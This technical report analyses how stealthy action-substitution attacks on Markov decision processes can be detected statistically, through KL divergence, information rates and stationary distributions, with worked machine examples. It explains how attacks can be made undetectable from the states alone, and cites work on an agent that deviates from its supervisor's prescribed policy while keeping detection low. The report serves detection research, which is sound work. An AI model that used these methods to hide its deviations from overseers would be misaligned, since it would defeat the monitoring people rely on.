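# Detecting stealthy attacks on Markov decision processes: hypothesis tests, ergodicity and stationary distributions

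## The controlled process, the attack and the operator's question

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system that moves from state to state in steps, partly at random and partly in response to chosen actions. Engineers use MDPs to plan how to control inventory, heating, vehicles and trading. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, usually treats the program's environment as an MDP.

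In an attack on the control channel, an intruder sits between the operator (also called the controller, victim or supervisor in the literature) and the equipment that carries out the operator's actions. The operator commands one action, the attacker substitutes another, and the operator sees only what the system does next. Because the system behaves randomly even without an attack, one odd outcome is usually weak evidence of tampering. The operator has to judge from a record of many steps whether the system's outcome probabilities have changed. Detection is therefore a statistical testing problem, and the answer depends heavily on the system's long-run behavior.

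### States, actions and the chain under a fixed policy

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule r(s, a), a distribution for the first state, and a kernel. The kernel P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the system is in state s and executes action a, regardless of earlier states and actions. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the operator chooses action a in state s, and it is stationary if these probabilities stay the same over time.

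Once the operator settles on a stationary policy, the choice of action is just one more source of randomness. The states by themselves then form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends at random on the present state alone. Its transition probabilities average the kernel over the actions:

T(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

For example, if an operator chooses with equal probability between a gentle setting that damages a machine with probability 0.05 and a rough one that damages it with probability 0.15, the probability of damage in the chain is 0.1.

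The running example is a machine with two states, Good and Worn. In Good the operator always commands "run", and the machine becomes Worn with probability 0.1 per step. In Worn the operator always commands "repair", which restores the machine to Good with probability 0.5 per step. The reward is 1 for each step in Good and 0 for each in Worn. Let x be the long-run share of time in Good. Departures from Good must balance arrivals, so 0.1x = 0.5(1 − x), which gives x = 5/6.

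### Long-run behaviour

A distribution over states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged. The machine's stationary distribution is 5/6 Good and 1/6 Worn, because after one step the probability of Good is still 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6.

A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other in one or more steps. The machine's chain is irreducible because 0.1 and 0.5 are both above zero. An irreducible chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution. If both probabilities were 0, the machine would stay in its starting state forever, and every distribution over the two states would be stationary.

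A chain is positive recurrent if the expected time to return to each state is finite. That time is one divided by the state's stationary probability, so the machine returns to Good after 1.2 steps on average and to Worn after 6. Every irreducible chain on a finite set is positive recurrent, but some chains on infinite sets are not. For example, a walker on the integers who steps up or down by 1 with equal probability is certain to return to the starting point, but the expected return time is infinite and the walk has no stationary distribution.

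A chain is periodic if it can return to a state only at multiples of some number of steps larger than 1. A machine that switched state at every step would have period 2. Its probability of being Good would alternate between 0 and 1, although its share of time in Good would approach 1/2.

The word "ergodic" has several meanings. Detection mostly needs the one in which long-run averages along a single record converge to the same values from every starting state, and the period-2 machine is ergodic in this sense. Many textbooks also require that the chain not be periodic, so that the probability of being in each state converges as the number of steps grows. The ordinary machine meets this stronger requirement. If it starts Worn, its probability of being Good is 0.5 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.78 after three, and converges to 0.833.

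### The attack

The main model comes from *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021). At each step, the operator observes the state s and sends a command a. The attacker observes both and executes an action b, drawn from an attack policy φ(b | s, a) that may be random. The system moves according to b. The operator sees the next state s′ but never b, and so attributes s′ to a.

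*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving program that commands a 90-degree left turn. The car turns 100 degrees, and the program records the result as the effect of a 90-degree turn.

From the operator's side, then, the attack replaces the normal kernel P with an attacked kernel Q:

Q(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b φ(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b)

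The formula also shows what limits the attacker. For each state and command, Q must be a mixture of the next-state distributions that the system's own actions can produce. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about attacks on learning programs. An attacker who can only swap actions has less power than one who falsifies observations or alters the environment, and has very little power when the actions are few and discrete.

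The attacker can be the actuator itself instead of an outsider on the communication line, as in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The mathematics is the same, but the operator's record differs. In that paper, the operator sees the sequence of states and learns the average reward only at the end. In Russo and Proutiere's model, the operator sees the states and commands and computes the reward from them, so the reward adds no evidence. Both papers analyse most fully the case where the attacker knows the kernel and the operator's policy. This assumption is pessimistic for the operator but sensible for judging a detector.

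This report uses two attacks on the machine as examples. In Attack A, the attacker replaces "run" with a harsher setting that wears the machine with probability 0.2, and leaves repairs unchanged. In Attack B, the attacker tosses a fair coin at every step and, on heads, replaces the command with "idle", which leaves the machine as it is. This halves the probabilities of wear and repair.

| | Good to Worn | Worn to Good | Long-run share Good | Average stay in Good, in steps | Average stay in Worn, in steps |
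|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 10 | 2 |
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5/7 | 5 | 2 |
| Attack B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5/6 | 20 | 4 |

Attack A lowers the average reward from 0.833 to 0.714. Attack B leaves the average at 0.833 and would hurt only an operator for whom one long breakdown is worse than two short ones.

Both papers assume that the chain has a unique stationary distribution under every policy, not just the operator's. They need the stronger assumption because swapping actions is equivalent to running a different policy on the same system, so the attacked process must also have a unique stationary distribution. The assumption is restrictive because it fails if the attacker has an action that damages the machine beyond repair.

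A further condition is that Q be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every transition with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. In other words, the attack never produces a transition that is impossible in normal operation. Attacks A and B satisfy this condition because every move between Good and Worn has positive probability in normal operation. If the machine had a third state, Broken, which it never entered under the operator's commands, an attack that sent it there with probability 0.001 per step would violate the condition. The operator could then infer an attack from the first breakdown with no risk of a false alarm. Russo and Proutiere therefore require absolute continuity of a stealthy attack, and point out that it is easy to verify where random disturbances affect the state.

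### Two hypotheses and two errors

The operator knows P and has to choose between two hypotheses, that P generated the record or that some attacked kernel Q did. A test is a rule that labels every possible record of n steps "normal" or "attack". When the system is normal, the test raises a false alarm by answering "attack" with probability α. When the system is under attack, the test misses the attack by answering "normal" with probability β.

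Neither α nor β means much alone, since an operator who never raises the alarm has α = 0 but β = 1. Santi and colleagues judge a test by the sum α + β. This operator has a sum of 1, and so does one who decides by tossing a coin, so a test with a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. If the record has the same distribution with and without the attack, no test can get a sum below 1, and the attack is exactly undetectable.

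Two measures of the difference between distributions connect the kernels with these errors. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. From Good, the next state is Good or Worn with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under normal operation and (0.8, 0.2) under Attack A, so the total variation for this step is 0.1. The smallest possible α + β is one minus the total variation between the two distributions of whatever the operator observes. An operator who sees only this step and declares an attack if the machine wears has α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, which add up to 0.9, the smallest sum any test on that step can achieve.

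The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution from another is the expected logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation under the distribution that comes first. For the same step, with the attack first,

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With the normal distribution first the result is about 0.037, so the order has to be stated every time. (Santi and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.044 nats into 0.064 bits.) If absolute continuity fails, the divergence with the attack first is infinite, as it should be when one observation can settle the matter.

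Total variation is the natural measure for a single decision, but KL divergence is much easier to handle over a long record because the contributions of successive steps add up. The long-run average contribution per step under attack is the information rate. Research on control-system security has largely adopted KL divergence as its measure of stealth. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) justifies this choice by the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which relates the divergence to how fast errors vanish as observations accumulate. This justification is asymptotic, and *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also uses KL divergence but warns that it may be the wrong measure when the record is short.

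### Why a small perturbation is not a stealthy one

Much of the literature on attacks against learning systems instead measures stealth by the size of the change. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture so slightly that the change should escape notice. Russo and Proutiere define the equivalent for the control channel, using a distance d between actions and a bound ε. An attack is (d, ε)-constrained if, for every state and every command a, the attacker executes only actions b with d(b, a) ≤ ε. The steering attack above meets this condition with ε = 10 degrees. The attacker can easily compute the most harmful such attack by solving an ordinary MDP with fewer actions.

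Russo and Proutiere have two objections to calling such an attack stealthy. One is that its visibility depends on the detection method. Keeping the altered signal close to the original protects the attacker from an operator who has a reference signal and measures how far the actual signal is from it. On the control channel, the operator never sees the executed action, so there is nothing to compare with the command. The attacker also may not know which distance measure the operator would use.

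Their other, more damaging objection is that a bound on the action ignores the dynamics. Suppose a system's next state is its present state plus the action plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the attacker adds 1 to every action. The KL divergence of the attacked next state from the normal one is 1/(2σ²). This is 0.5 nats per step when σ = 1 and 0.005 when σ = 10, so the same perturbation yields a hundred times less evidence in the noisier system. Without noise, a single step is enough to reveal the attack. A large change to the action can also be undetectable, because two very different actions may lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and swapping them would leave no trace in the states.

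Russo and Proutiere compared the two notions on a simulated inventory problem, in which the operator orders stock against uncertain demand. One attack kept the executed action within a distance of 3 of the command. The other kept a KL-based measure of detectability within 0.21. They tuned both attacks to do similar damage and ran the same detector against each, a running sum of evidence known as CUSUM. The detector took roughly three times as long to catch the detectability-bounded attack. If anything, the comparison favored the size-bounded attack, because Russo and Proutiere had to restrict its actions further to keep the information rate from becoming infinite. Without that restriction, it could have stayed within its bound and still produced a transition that is impossible in normal operation. The factor of three comes from one small problem and should not be assumed to hold for other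 systems. The size bound's failure to exclude impossible transitions is more general, because the bound is defined without reference to the kernel.

A bound on size is still useful because it can describe what the attacker can physically do. Russo and Proutiere note that an attack can satisfy both kinds of limit at once.

Size-based measures are still common, especially in work on falsified observations. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) counts a smaller maximum change as better stealth, though it also reports how well an anomaly detector catches the attack. It gives no distance for a rival attack that manipulates actions directly, because that attack adds no perturbation to measure. *CIVA* (2026) describes a "detectability-aware" attack on camera images that penalises departures from a predicted image, but the penalty is still a distance and the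 change still has a fixed bound. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes more account of the dynamics by checking whether a falsified state could have followed from the states the program saw before it. That test would catch an impossible transition but not Attack A or Attack B, in which every transition is possible and only the frequencies are wrong.

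## What a record of states, actions and rewards can reveal

To detect Attack A or Attack B, the operator has to compare the record's probability under the attack with its probability in normal operation. The log-likelihood ratio does this by dividing the first probability by the second and taking the natural logarithm of the result, so a positive value favours attack and a negative value favours normal operation.

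The next state depends only on the present state and the executed action, so the probability of a long record is a product with one factor per step, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. The size of each term depends on whether the operator records only the states, the states and the commands, or the rewards as well.

### States only

An operator who records only the states sees a Markov chain. In normal operation its transition probabilities are T(s, s′), the average of the normal kernel over the operator's commands. Under attack they are

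T_Q(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s′ | s, a)

and a step from s to s′ contributes

ln [ T_Q(s, s′) / T(s, s′) ]

For the machine, the contributions in nats are:

| Step | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Good to Good | −0.118 | 0.054 |
| Good to Worn | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Worn to Worn | 0 | 0.405 |
| Worn to Good | 0 | −0.693 |

The record Good, Good, Worn, Worn, Good contains each of these steps once. For Attack A the sum is 0.575, so the record is about 1.8 times as probable under the attack as in normal operation. For Attack B the sum is −0.927, so the record is about 2.5 times as probable in normal operation as under the attack. The same record can therefore be evidence for one attack and against another, but five states are too few to establish whether either attack is happening.

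The order of the steps makes no difference. Santi and colleagues show that the ratio depends on the record only through how often each transition occurs. (They put normal operation on top of the fraction and divide by the number of steps, so their ratio has the opposite sign and a different scale.)

Because T_Q averages over everything the attacker executes, an attacker can dilute a conspicuous action with ordinary ones. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) gives an example in which the observer sees the states but not the actions. An agent is instructed to take one action but wants to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.2. If it always takes a different action that serves this goal, the KL divergence of the resulting record from the normal one is 2.30 nats. If it takes that action only 11% of the time and otherwise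 follows its instructions, it still meets its goal, and the divergence falls to 0.04 nats.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the states

With the right mixture, the evidence disappears altogether. Santi and colleagues prove that an attack is exactly undetectable from the states if and only if it leaves the state chain's transition matrix unchanged, so that T_Q(s, s′) = T(s, s′) for every pair of states. If the matrices are equal, every sequence of states has the same probability with and without the attack. If they differ, the transition frequencies in a long enough record give the attack away, because under the paper's assumptions the system keeps returning to every state. (The labels in the paper are confusing. Santi and colleagues define an attack as ε-covert if the best test has α + β = 1 − ε, which would make an undetectable attack 0-covert, but in the theorem they call it 1-covert.)

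Linear algebra shows whether such an attack exists, one state at a time. Let Δ(a) be the change that the attack makes to the probability of executing action a in state s. The transition probabilities out of s stay the same if

Σ_a Δ(a) P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every next state s′

Santi and colleagues write this condition as CΔ = 0, where the matrix C has one column for each action. Each column lists the action's next-state probabilities, followed by a 1 that forces the changes to sum to zero. The rank of C is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank equals the number of actions, the only solution is Δ = 0, so the attacker cannot change the mix of executed actions without changing the behaviour of the states. If the rank is lower, the equation has other solutions.

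A rank lower than the number of actions is necessary for an undetectable change but not always sufficient, because an attacker can't execute an action with negative probability. Suppose three actions are available in Good, "run", the harsher setting and "idle", and they wear the machine with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0. There are only two possible next states, so the rank is at most 2. If the operator's usual command is "run", an attacker can replace it with the harsher setting or "idle", chosen with equal probability. The probability of wear stays at 0.1, so the states don't reveal the change. But if the usual command is the harsher setting, no such attack exists, because any mixture that includes "run" or "idle" wears the machine with probability below 0.2. The rank is the same in both cases. A lower rank is sufficient only if the policy gives every action a positive probability, a condition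 that Santi and colleagues do not mention.

The paper's appendix gives three examples. In one, actions 1 and 3 both lead to the same two next states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while action 2 leads to them with equal probability. The operator always commands action 1, which has a reward of 5. The attacker instead executes action 3, which has a reward of 4, and the switch can't be detected from the states because both actions have the same next-state probabilities. In another example, two actions have next-state probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the operator picks each half the time. The matrix of these probabilities has rank 2, the same as the number of actions, so any change in how often the attacker executes each action is visible in the states.

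The remaining example contains an error. It has three actions, three next states and a policy that picks each action with probability 1/3. Santi and colleagues conclude that the attacker can move probability freely between actions 2 and 3. However, each row of their matrix should hold one action's next-state probabilities, and only the columns sum to 1. If the columns are used instead, the three actions have next-state probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.567, 0.217, 0.217) and (0.473, 0.263, 0.263). Moving all of action 2's share to action 3 would then lower the probability of the first next state from 0.613 to 0.582, which would be detectable in a long record.

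A different undetectable attack still exists. Action 2 has exactly the same effect on the next state as choosing action 1 with probability 2/7 and action 3 with probability 5/7, so the attacker can substitute either for the other. Eliminating action 2 changes the probabilities of executing actions 1, 2 and 3 from 1/3 each to 3/7, 0 and 4/7. Using action 2 as much as possible changes them to 1/5, 4/5 and 0.

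The attacker can find the most harmful undetectable attack by solving a small linear program in each state. Since the attack does not affect where the system goes next, the attacker only has to minimise the expected reward of the current step. In the corrected example, the attacker never uses action 2 if its reward is higher than the mixture's, and uses it as much as possible if its reward is lower.

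### What the commands add

Now suppose the operator also records the commands. From state s, the probability of commanding a and then moving to s′ is π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) in normal operation and π(a | s) Q(s′ | s, a) under attack. The operator chooses commands in the same way in both cases, so the policy's probabilities cancel. As Russo and Proutiere show, the contribution of the step is

ln [ Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ]

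The policy determines which commands appear in the record, but given the command, the evidence depends only on the two kernels. The policy does not cancel in the states-only ratio, because its probabilities are inside the sums over actions.

If the operator always gives the same command in a given state, as with the machine, recording the commands adds nothing. The two ratios differ only when commands vary within a state, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that in every state a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One action leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and both otherwise lead to state 2. If the attacker swaps the two actions, the next state is still 1 with probability 0.5, so the state chain is unchanged and the states alone provide no evidence of the attack.

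With the commands on record, a step contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 if the outcome is the likely one for the swapped action and −2.20 if it is the likely one for the commanded action. Under attack these cases have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an average of

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats per step

Under attack, the first five steps all fit the swap with probability 59%. Such a record is 9⁵ = 59,049 times as likely under attack as in normal operation.

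This swap does not reduce the average reward, because the attacker executes each action as often as the operator intended. It would mislead an operator who is still learning what the actions do, because the operator would credit each action with the other's effects.

Discarding the commands cannot increase the evidence of an attack, because no transformation of the data can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Karabag and colleagues state this general form of the data-processing inequality. For an attack to be exactly undetectable from states and commands together, Q(s′ | s, a) must equal P(s′ | s, a) for every state and command that occurs. Differences that average out over the commands would still make the attack detectable.

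In the corrected three-action example, the attacker can still replace action 2 with the mixture of actions 1 and 3, because the mixture matches action 2 exactly. The reverse attack no longer works. To execute action 2 more often, the attacker has to override commands for actions 1 and 3, and no mixture that includes action 2 reproduces either of them. If the attacker overrides every command for action 3 and 40% of the commands for action 1, each visit to the state contributes about 0.014 nats of evidence on average, although the states alone contain no evidence of the attack.

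A record of executed actions would reveal different attacks. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) studies a supervisor who gives an agent a randomised policy and then observes the states and the agent's executed actions. The system responds to an executed action in the same way whether or not the agent is obedient, so the kernel cancels from the log-likelihood ratio. Each step contributes ln [π′(b | s) / π(b | s)], where b is the executed action and π′ is the policy that the agent follows. Such a supervisor could detect the coin toss between the harsher setting and "idle", which changes the mix of executed actions, but not the swap of two equally frequent actions, which leaves the mix unchanged. An operator who had both the commands and the executed actions could simply compare them.

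### Steps that cannot happen in normal operation

When absolute continuity fails, a single step can make an infinite contribution and prove that an attack occurred. A fuller record makes such steps easier to recognise. Suppose the actions in the swap example led to state 1 with probabilities 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The states would still look like fair coin tosses, but an operator who could also see the commands would discover the swap at the first step.

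However, the impossible step may take a long time to appear. If an attack produces one with probability 0.001 per step, the average wait is 1,000 steps. An operator who relies on this evidence alone misses the attack with probability 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.007 after 5,000. The KL divergence is infinite from the start, so an infinite divergence does not imply quick detection. Protection against false alarms also depends on the accuracy of the normal kernel. If the operator's model assigns zero probability to a fault that occasionally happens, the first such fault will look like proof of an attack.

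A transition that has probability 0 under normal operation exposes the attacker with certainty, so an attacker who wants to avoid this must give up every action that could produce one. Karabag and colleagues delete these actions and check whether the attacker can still reach its goal with the rest. The operator's choice of policy also matters, since in one of their examples prescribing a different action raises the smallest divergence the attacker can achieve from zero to infinity. Patil and colleagues point out that if both the system and the prescribed policy are deterministic, any deviation has a positive probability of giving the agent away with certainty.

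### Rewards

Rewards add evidence only if they depend on what the attacker does. In the main model of Russo and Proutiere they do not, because the operator computes them from the states and commands. (Their paragraph on limitations gives the opposite assumption, that the reward depends on the executed action. The version in the main text is the one that fits their formulas.)

In other systems, the environment determines the reward from the action that is executed. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, for example, the attacker replaces the action the learning program commanded, and the program stores its original command with the reward and next state that the attacker's action produced. An attacker could create an identical entry by leaving the action alone and editing the stored command afterwards, so a single entry does not show whether the attacker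 changed the action or the record.

When rewards are deterministic and the operator observes each one, a single reward can reveal an attack. In the earlier example, the attacker executes action 3, which gives a reward of 4, instead of action 1, which gives 5. An operator who saw every reward would notice the first substitution. The attack is undetectable in the model of Santi and colleagues because their operator does not see individual rewards. The average reward over a long run would also reveal the shortfall, but their tests use only the states.

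Russo and Proutiere therefore require random rewards for the detection problem to be well posed, but randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient. A deterministic reward reveals nothing if the substituted action gives the same reward, as in the machine, where every step in Good earns a reward of 1. A random reward still exposes the attacker if it takes a value that the commanded action could never produce. Where the possible values overlap, evidence builds up gradually, and more slowly when the rewards are noisier.

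### When one hidden action drives both reward and next state

Let q(r | s, b) be the probability of reward r when the system executes b in state s. Suppose that, given the state and the executed action, the reward and the next state are independent. In normal operation their joint probability is then q(r | s, a) P(s′ | s, a). Under attack, a single hidden action b affects both, and the joint probability is

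J(r, s′ | s, a) = Σ_b φ(b | s, a) q(r | s, b) P(s′ | s, b)

The step therefore contributes

ln [ J(r, s′ | s, a) / ( q(r | s, a) P(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Russo and Proutiere instead add a reward term to the state term:

ln [ q_φ(r | s, a) / q(r | s, a) ] + ln [ Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ]

where q_φ is the average of q over the attacker's choice of action. The two expressions agree if the attacker always replaces a given command in a given state with the same action. They generally disagree if the attacker randomises. The reward is then a clue to which action the attacker chose, and so to where the system is likely to go next, and the sum ignores this connection.

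An example that is not in their paper shows how much this can matter. In normal operation, the reward and the next state are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The attacker chooses with equal probability between two actions. The first makes the reward and the next state each 1 with probability 0.9, independently, and the second does the same with probability 0.1. Considered separately, the reward and the next state are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a reward of 1 makes it 90% likely that the attacker chose the first action, which raises the probability that the next state is also 1 from 0.5 to 0.82.

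| Reward and next state | Probability, normal | Probability, attack | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.495 |
| Different | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.022 |

The average contribution under attack is 0.82 × 0.495 − 0.18 × 1.022 ≈ 0.222 nats per step. Russo and Proutiere's sum is zero at every step, which would make the attack exactly undetectable.

In general, the average of their sum is too low by the mutual information between the reward and the next state under attack, given the state and the command. Mutual information is the KL divergence of a joint distribution from the product of its marginal distributions, and it is zero only if the two quantities are independent. An operator who used the sum would lose this evidence, and an attacker who relied on it could badly underestimate the risk of detection.

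The error does not affect the attacks that Russo and Proutiere propose to compute for emitted rewards, because there they limit an upper bound on the sum instead of the sum itself. The bound averages the divergences of the individual substituted actions. It is valid because the divergence of a mixture never exceeds the average divergence of its parts. In the coin example, the bound is 0.736 nats per step, and the true value is 0.222.

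## Why the stationary distribution sets the rate of evidence

Each step of the record adds a term to the log-likelihood ratio, and the size of the term depends on the transition. If the attack stays the same, the sum grows at a nearly constant rate over a long record. Anyone who knows the two kernels can calculate this rate in advance using the long-run frequency of each transition, which follows from the stationary distribution.

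### From a sum to an average

Suppose the operator records only the states. Let N(s, s′) be the number of steps from s to s′ in a record of n steps. The average contribution per step is

Σ_{s, s′} [ N(s, s′) / n ] ln [ T_Q(s, s′) / T(s, s′) ]

The logarithms are fixed numbers, so the average converges if the fractions N(s, s′)/n do. The ergodic theorem for Markov chains provides most of the proof that they do. In an irreducible, positive recurrent chain, the share of time spent in each state converges with probability 1 to that state's stationary probability, whatever the starting state.

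In the proof given in the lecture notes *Section 11 Long-term behaviour of Markov chains*, irreducibility and recurrence ensure that the chain reaches any given state s and keeps returning to it. The chain has no memory, so the times between successive visits are independent and have the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average converges to the expected return time m, so the chain makes about n/m visits in n steps. Positive recurrence keeps m finite, so the long-run share of time spent in s, 1/m, is above zero.

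After every visit to s, the system draws the next state afresh from T_Q(s, ·). The fraction of visits to s that lead to s′ therefore converges to T_Q(s, s′), and N(s, s′)/n, the fraction of all transitions that go from s to s′, converges to μ_Q(s) T_Q(s, s′), where μ_Q is the stationary distribution of the attacked chain.

Without positive recurrence, evidence can keep accumulating while the average per step falls towards zero. Suppose an attacker changes the integer walker's probability of stepping up from 0.5 to 0.6, but only at 0. Each visit to 0 then yields 0.020 nats on average. A walker that starts at 0 returns about 80 times in 10,000 steps and about 800 times in a million, so a record 100 times as long contains only about 10 times the evidence.

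The proof does not require aperiodicity, because it uses only the average time between visits. For example, a robot leaves its depot for site 1 or site 2 with equal probability and returns on the next step, so it can be at the depot only on every second step. An attacker raises the probability of site 1 to 0.8. Departures from the depot then yield 0.193 nats of evidence on average and returns yield none, so the average over the whole record converges to 0.096 nats per step. The probability that the robot is at the depot on a given step never converges, but this does not affect the long-run rate at which evidence accumulates.

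Some papers nevertheless assume aperiodicity. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) gives the resulting formula for chains that are irreducible and aperiodic, whereas *Synwalk* (2021) requires only irreducibility. A finite chain need not even be irreducible, as long as it ends up in the same closed group of states from every starting point. States that the system passes through at the start and never revisits don't affect the long-run average. An attack that creates several closed groups needs separate treatment, because the average can then depend on which group the system enters.

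### The information rate

Replacing the fractions with their limits gives the information rate:

I = Σ_s μ_Q(s) Σ_{s′} T_Q(s, s′) ln [ T_Q(s, s′) / T(s, s′) ]

The inner sum is the KL divergence of the attacked next-state distribution from the normal one in state s. The rate is the average of these divergences, weighted by the share of time the attacked system spends in each state. For an operator who also records the commands, Russo and Proutiere define the rate as

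I = Σ_s μ_Q(s) Σ_a π(a | s) KL( Q(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) )

with the attacked kernel first in the divergence. They call an attack ε-stealthy if I is at most ε.

The ergodic theorem describes the average along one record. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024), a paper on sorting records by the chain that produced them, derives the same limit for the expected average. The KL divergence between the distributions of two whole records is therefore roughly proportional to their length. The paper's rule of thumb is that doubling the length squares the misclassification rate, for example reducing it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

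For the machine, the two attacks work out as follows:

| Attack | State | Share of time under attack | Divergence in nats | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 5/7 | 0.0444 | 0.0317 |
| A | Worn | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Good | 5/6 | 0.0167 | 0.0139 |
| B | Worn | 1/6 | 0.1308 | 0.0218 |

Attack A has an information rate of (5/7) × 0.0444 = 0.0317 nats per step, all of it from the Good state, because the attacker does not alter repairs. Attack B has a rate of 0.0139 + 0.0218 = 0.0357. After 1,000 steps, the expected log-likelihood ratio is about 32 for Attack A and 36 for Attack B. Attack B is slightly easier to detect, even though it changes neither the machine's stationary distribution nor its average reward.

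In normal operation the same log-likelihood ratio drifts downwards, and its average per step converges to −0.0306 for Attack A and −0.0412 for Attack B. The magnitudes differ from the attack rates because the divergences now take the normal kernel as their first argument and are weighted by the normal stationary distribution.

### Rare states and shifting weights

A large change to the kernel produces little evidence if the system rarely visits the state it affects. *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) compares two chains that differ only in their transitions out of one state, which both chains visit with probability p at every step. The KL divergence between records of m states is exactly (m − 1) × p × D, where D is the divergence between the two next-state distributions from that state. If D is 1 nat and p is 0.001, the rate is 0.001 nats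 per step, about a thirtieth of the rate for Attack A.

However, a large divergence can offset a low weight. Under Attack B, the machine spends only a sixth of its time in Worn, but this state supplies 61% of the evidence. The attacker halves the probability of leaving either state, and the change is much easier to detect in Worn because the machine normally leaves it half the time.

The weights must come from the attacked chain, because that chain produces the record. Using the normal chain's shares for Attack A would give (5/6) × 0.0444 = 0.0370 nats per step, which is 17% too high. Attack A makes the machine spend less time in Good, the only state that provides evidence of the attack, so it is harder to detect than the normal shares would suggest.

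Using the normal stationary distribution can also underestimate the rate of evidence. Suppose an attacker leaves the probability of wear unchanged but halves the probability of repair, from 0.5 to 0.25. Each step from Worn then yields 0.1308 nats on average. Weighting this by 1/6, the normal share of time in Worn, would give a rate of 0.0218 nats per step, but the slower repairs raise that share to 2/7, so the true rate is 0.0374. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to consider where each substitution sends the system as well as how easy it is to detect at that step.

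### State frequencies and pair frequencies

Many simple monitors count how often the system is in each state and compare the counts with the stationary distribution. Given enough data, such a monitor detects Attack A, but under Attack B the counts converge to the values the operator expects.

Attack B is an instance of a general construction. The textbook chapter *Limit behavior 2* defines the "lazy version" of a chain, which stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves as the original chain would. Staying and moving both preserve a stationary distribution of the original chain, so the lazy version has the same one. The probability of staying need not be 1/2. If the attacker substitutes "idle" nine times out of ten, the information rate rises to 0.142 nats per step, four times the rate of Attack B, but the shares of time in Good and Worn still do not change. The attack requires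 a system that sometimes stays put in normal operation. The robot always leaves its depot, so an attacker would be exposed the first time it idled there.

Different kernels that share a stationary distribution are easy to construct. *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes* (2018) builds a series of different transition matrices that all have a uniform stationary distribution, and uses the KL divergence between their records in a proof.

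Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, conclude that testing the stationary distribution is insufficient. They instead look for a change in the pair distribution, the long-run frequency of each pair of consecutive states:

| Pair | Normal | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Good | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.792 |
| Good, Worn | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
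| Worn, Good | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Worn, Worn | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Attack B halves the frequency of switches in both directions. It makes stays in both states longer and keeps the share of time in Good the same.

The pair distribution contains everything one can learn about the kernel from a long record of states. Summing the frequencies of all pairs that begin with s gives the stationary probability of s, and dividing each frequency by that sum gives the transition probabilities out of s. Two chains with the same pair distribution therefore have the same transition probabilities out of every state they keep visiting. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for general state spaces and build a detector on it. Their condition for distinguishing two kernels is that the kernels differ on a set of states with positive stationary probability. A change to the transition probabilities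 out of a state the system never enters would not affect the record.

Santi and colleagues give a formula that separates the two kinds of evidence. The information rate equals the KL divergence between the two pair distributions minus the KL divergence between the two stationary distributions, with the attacked distribution first in both. For Attack A this is 0.0756 − 0.0439 = 0.0317. For Attack B it is 0.0357 − 0 = 0.0357, so all the evidence is in the transitions. The subtraction is needed because the second state of one pair is the first state of the next, so treating the pairs as separate observations would count each state twice.

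An operator who monitors state frequencies and treats the states as independent draws would overstate the evidence, calculating 0.0439 nats per step for Attack A when the complete record contains only 0.0317. The machine tends to stay in its present state, so ten consecutive observations of Good are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

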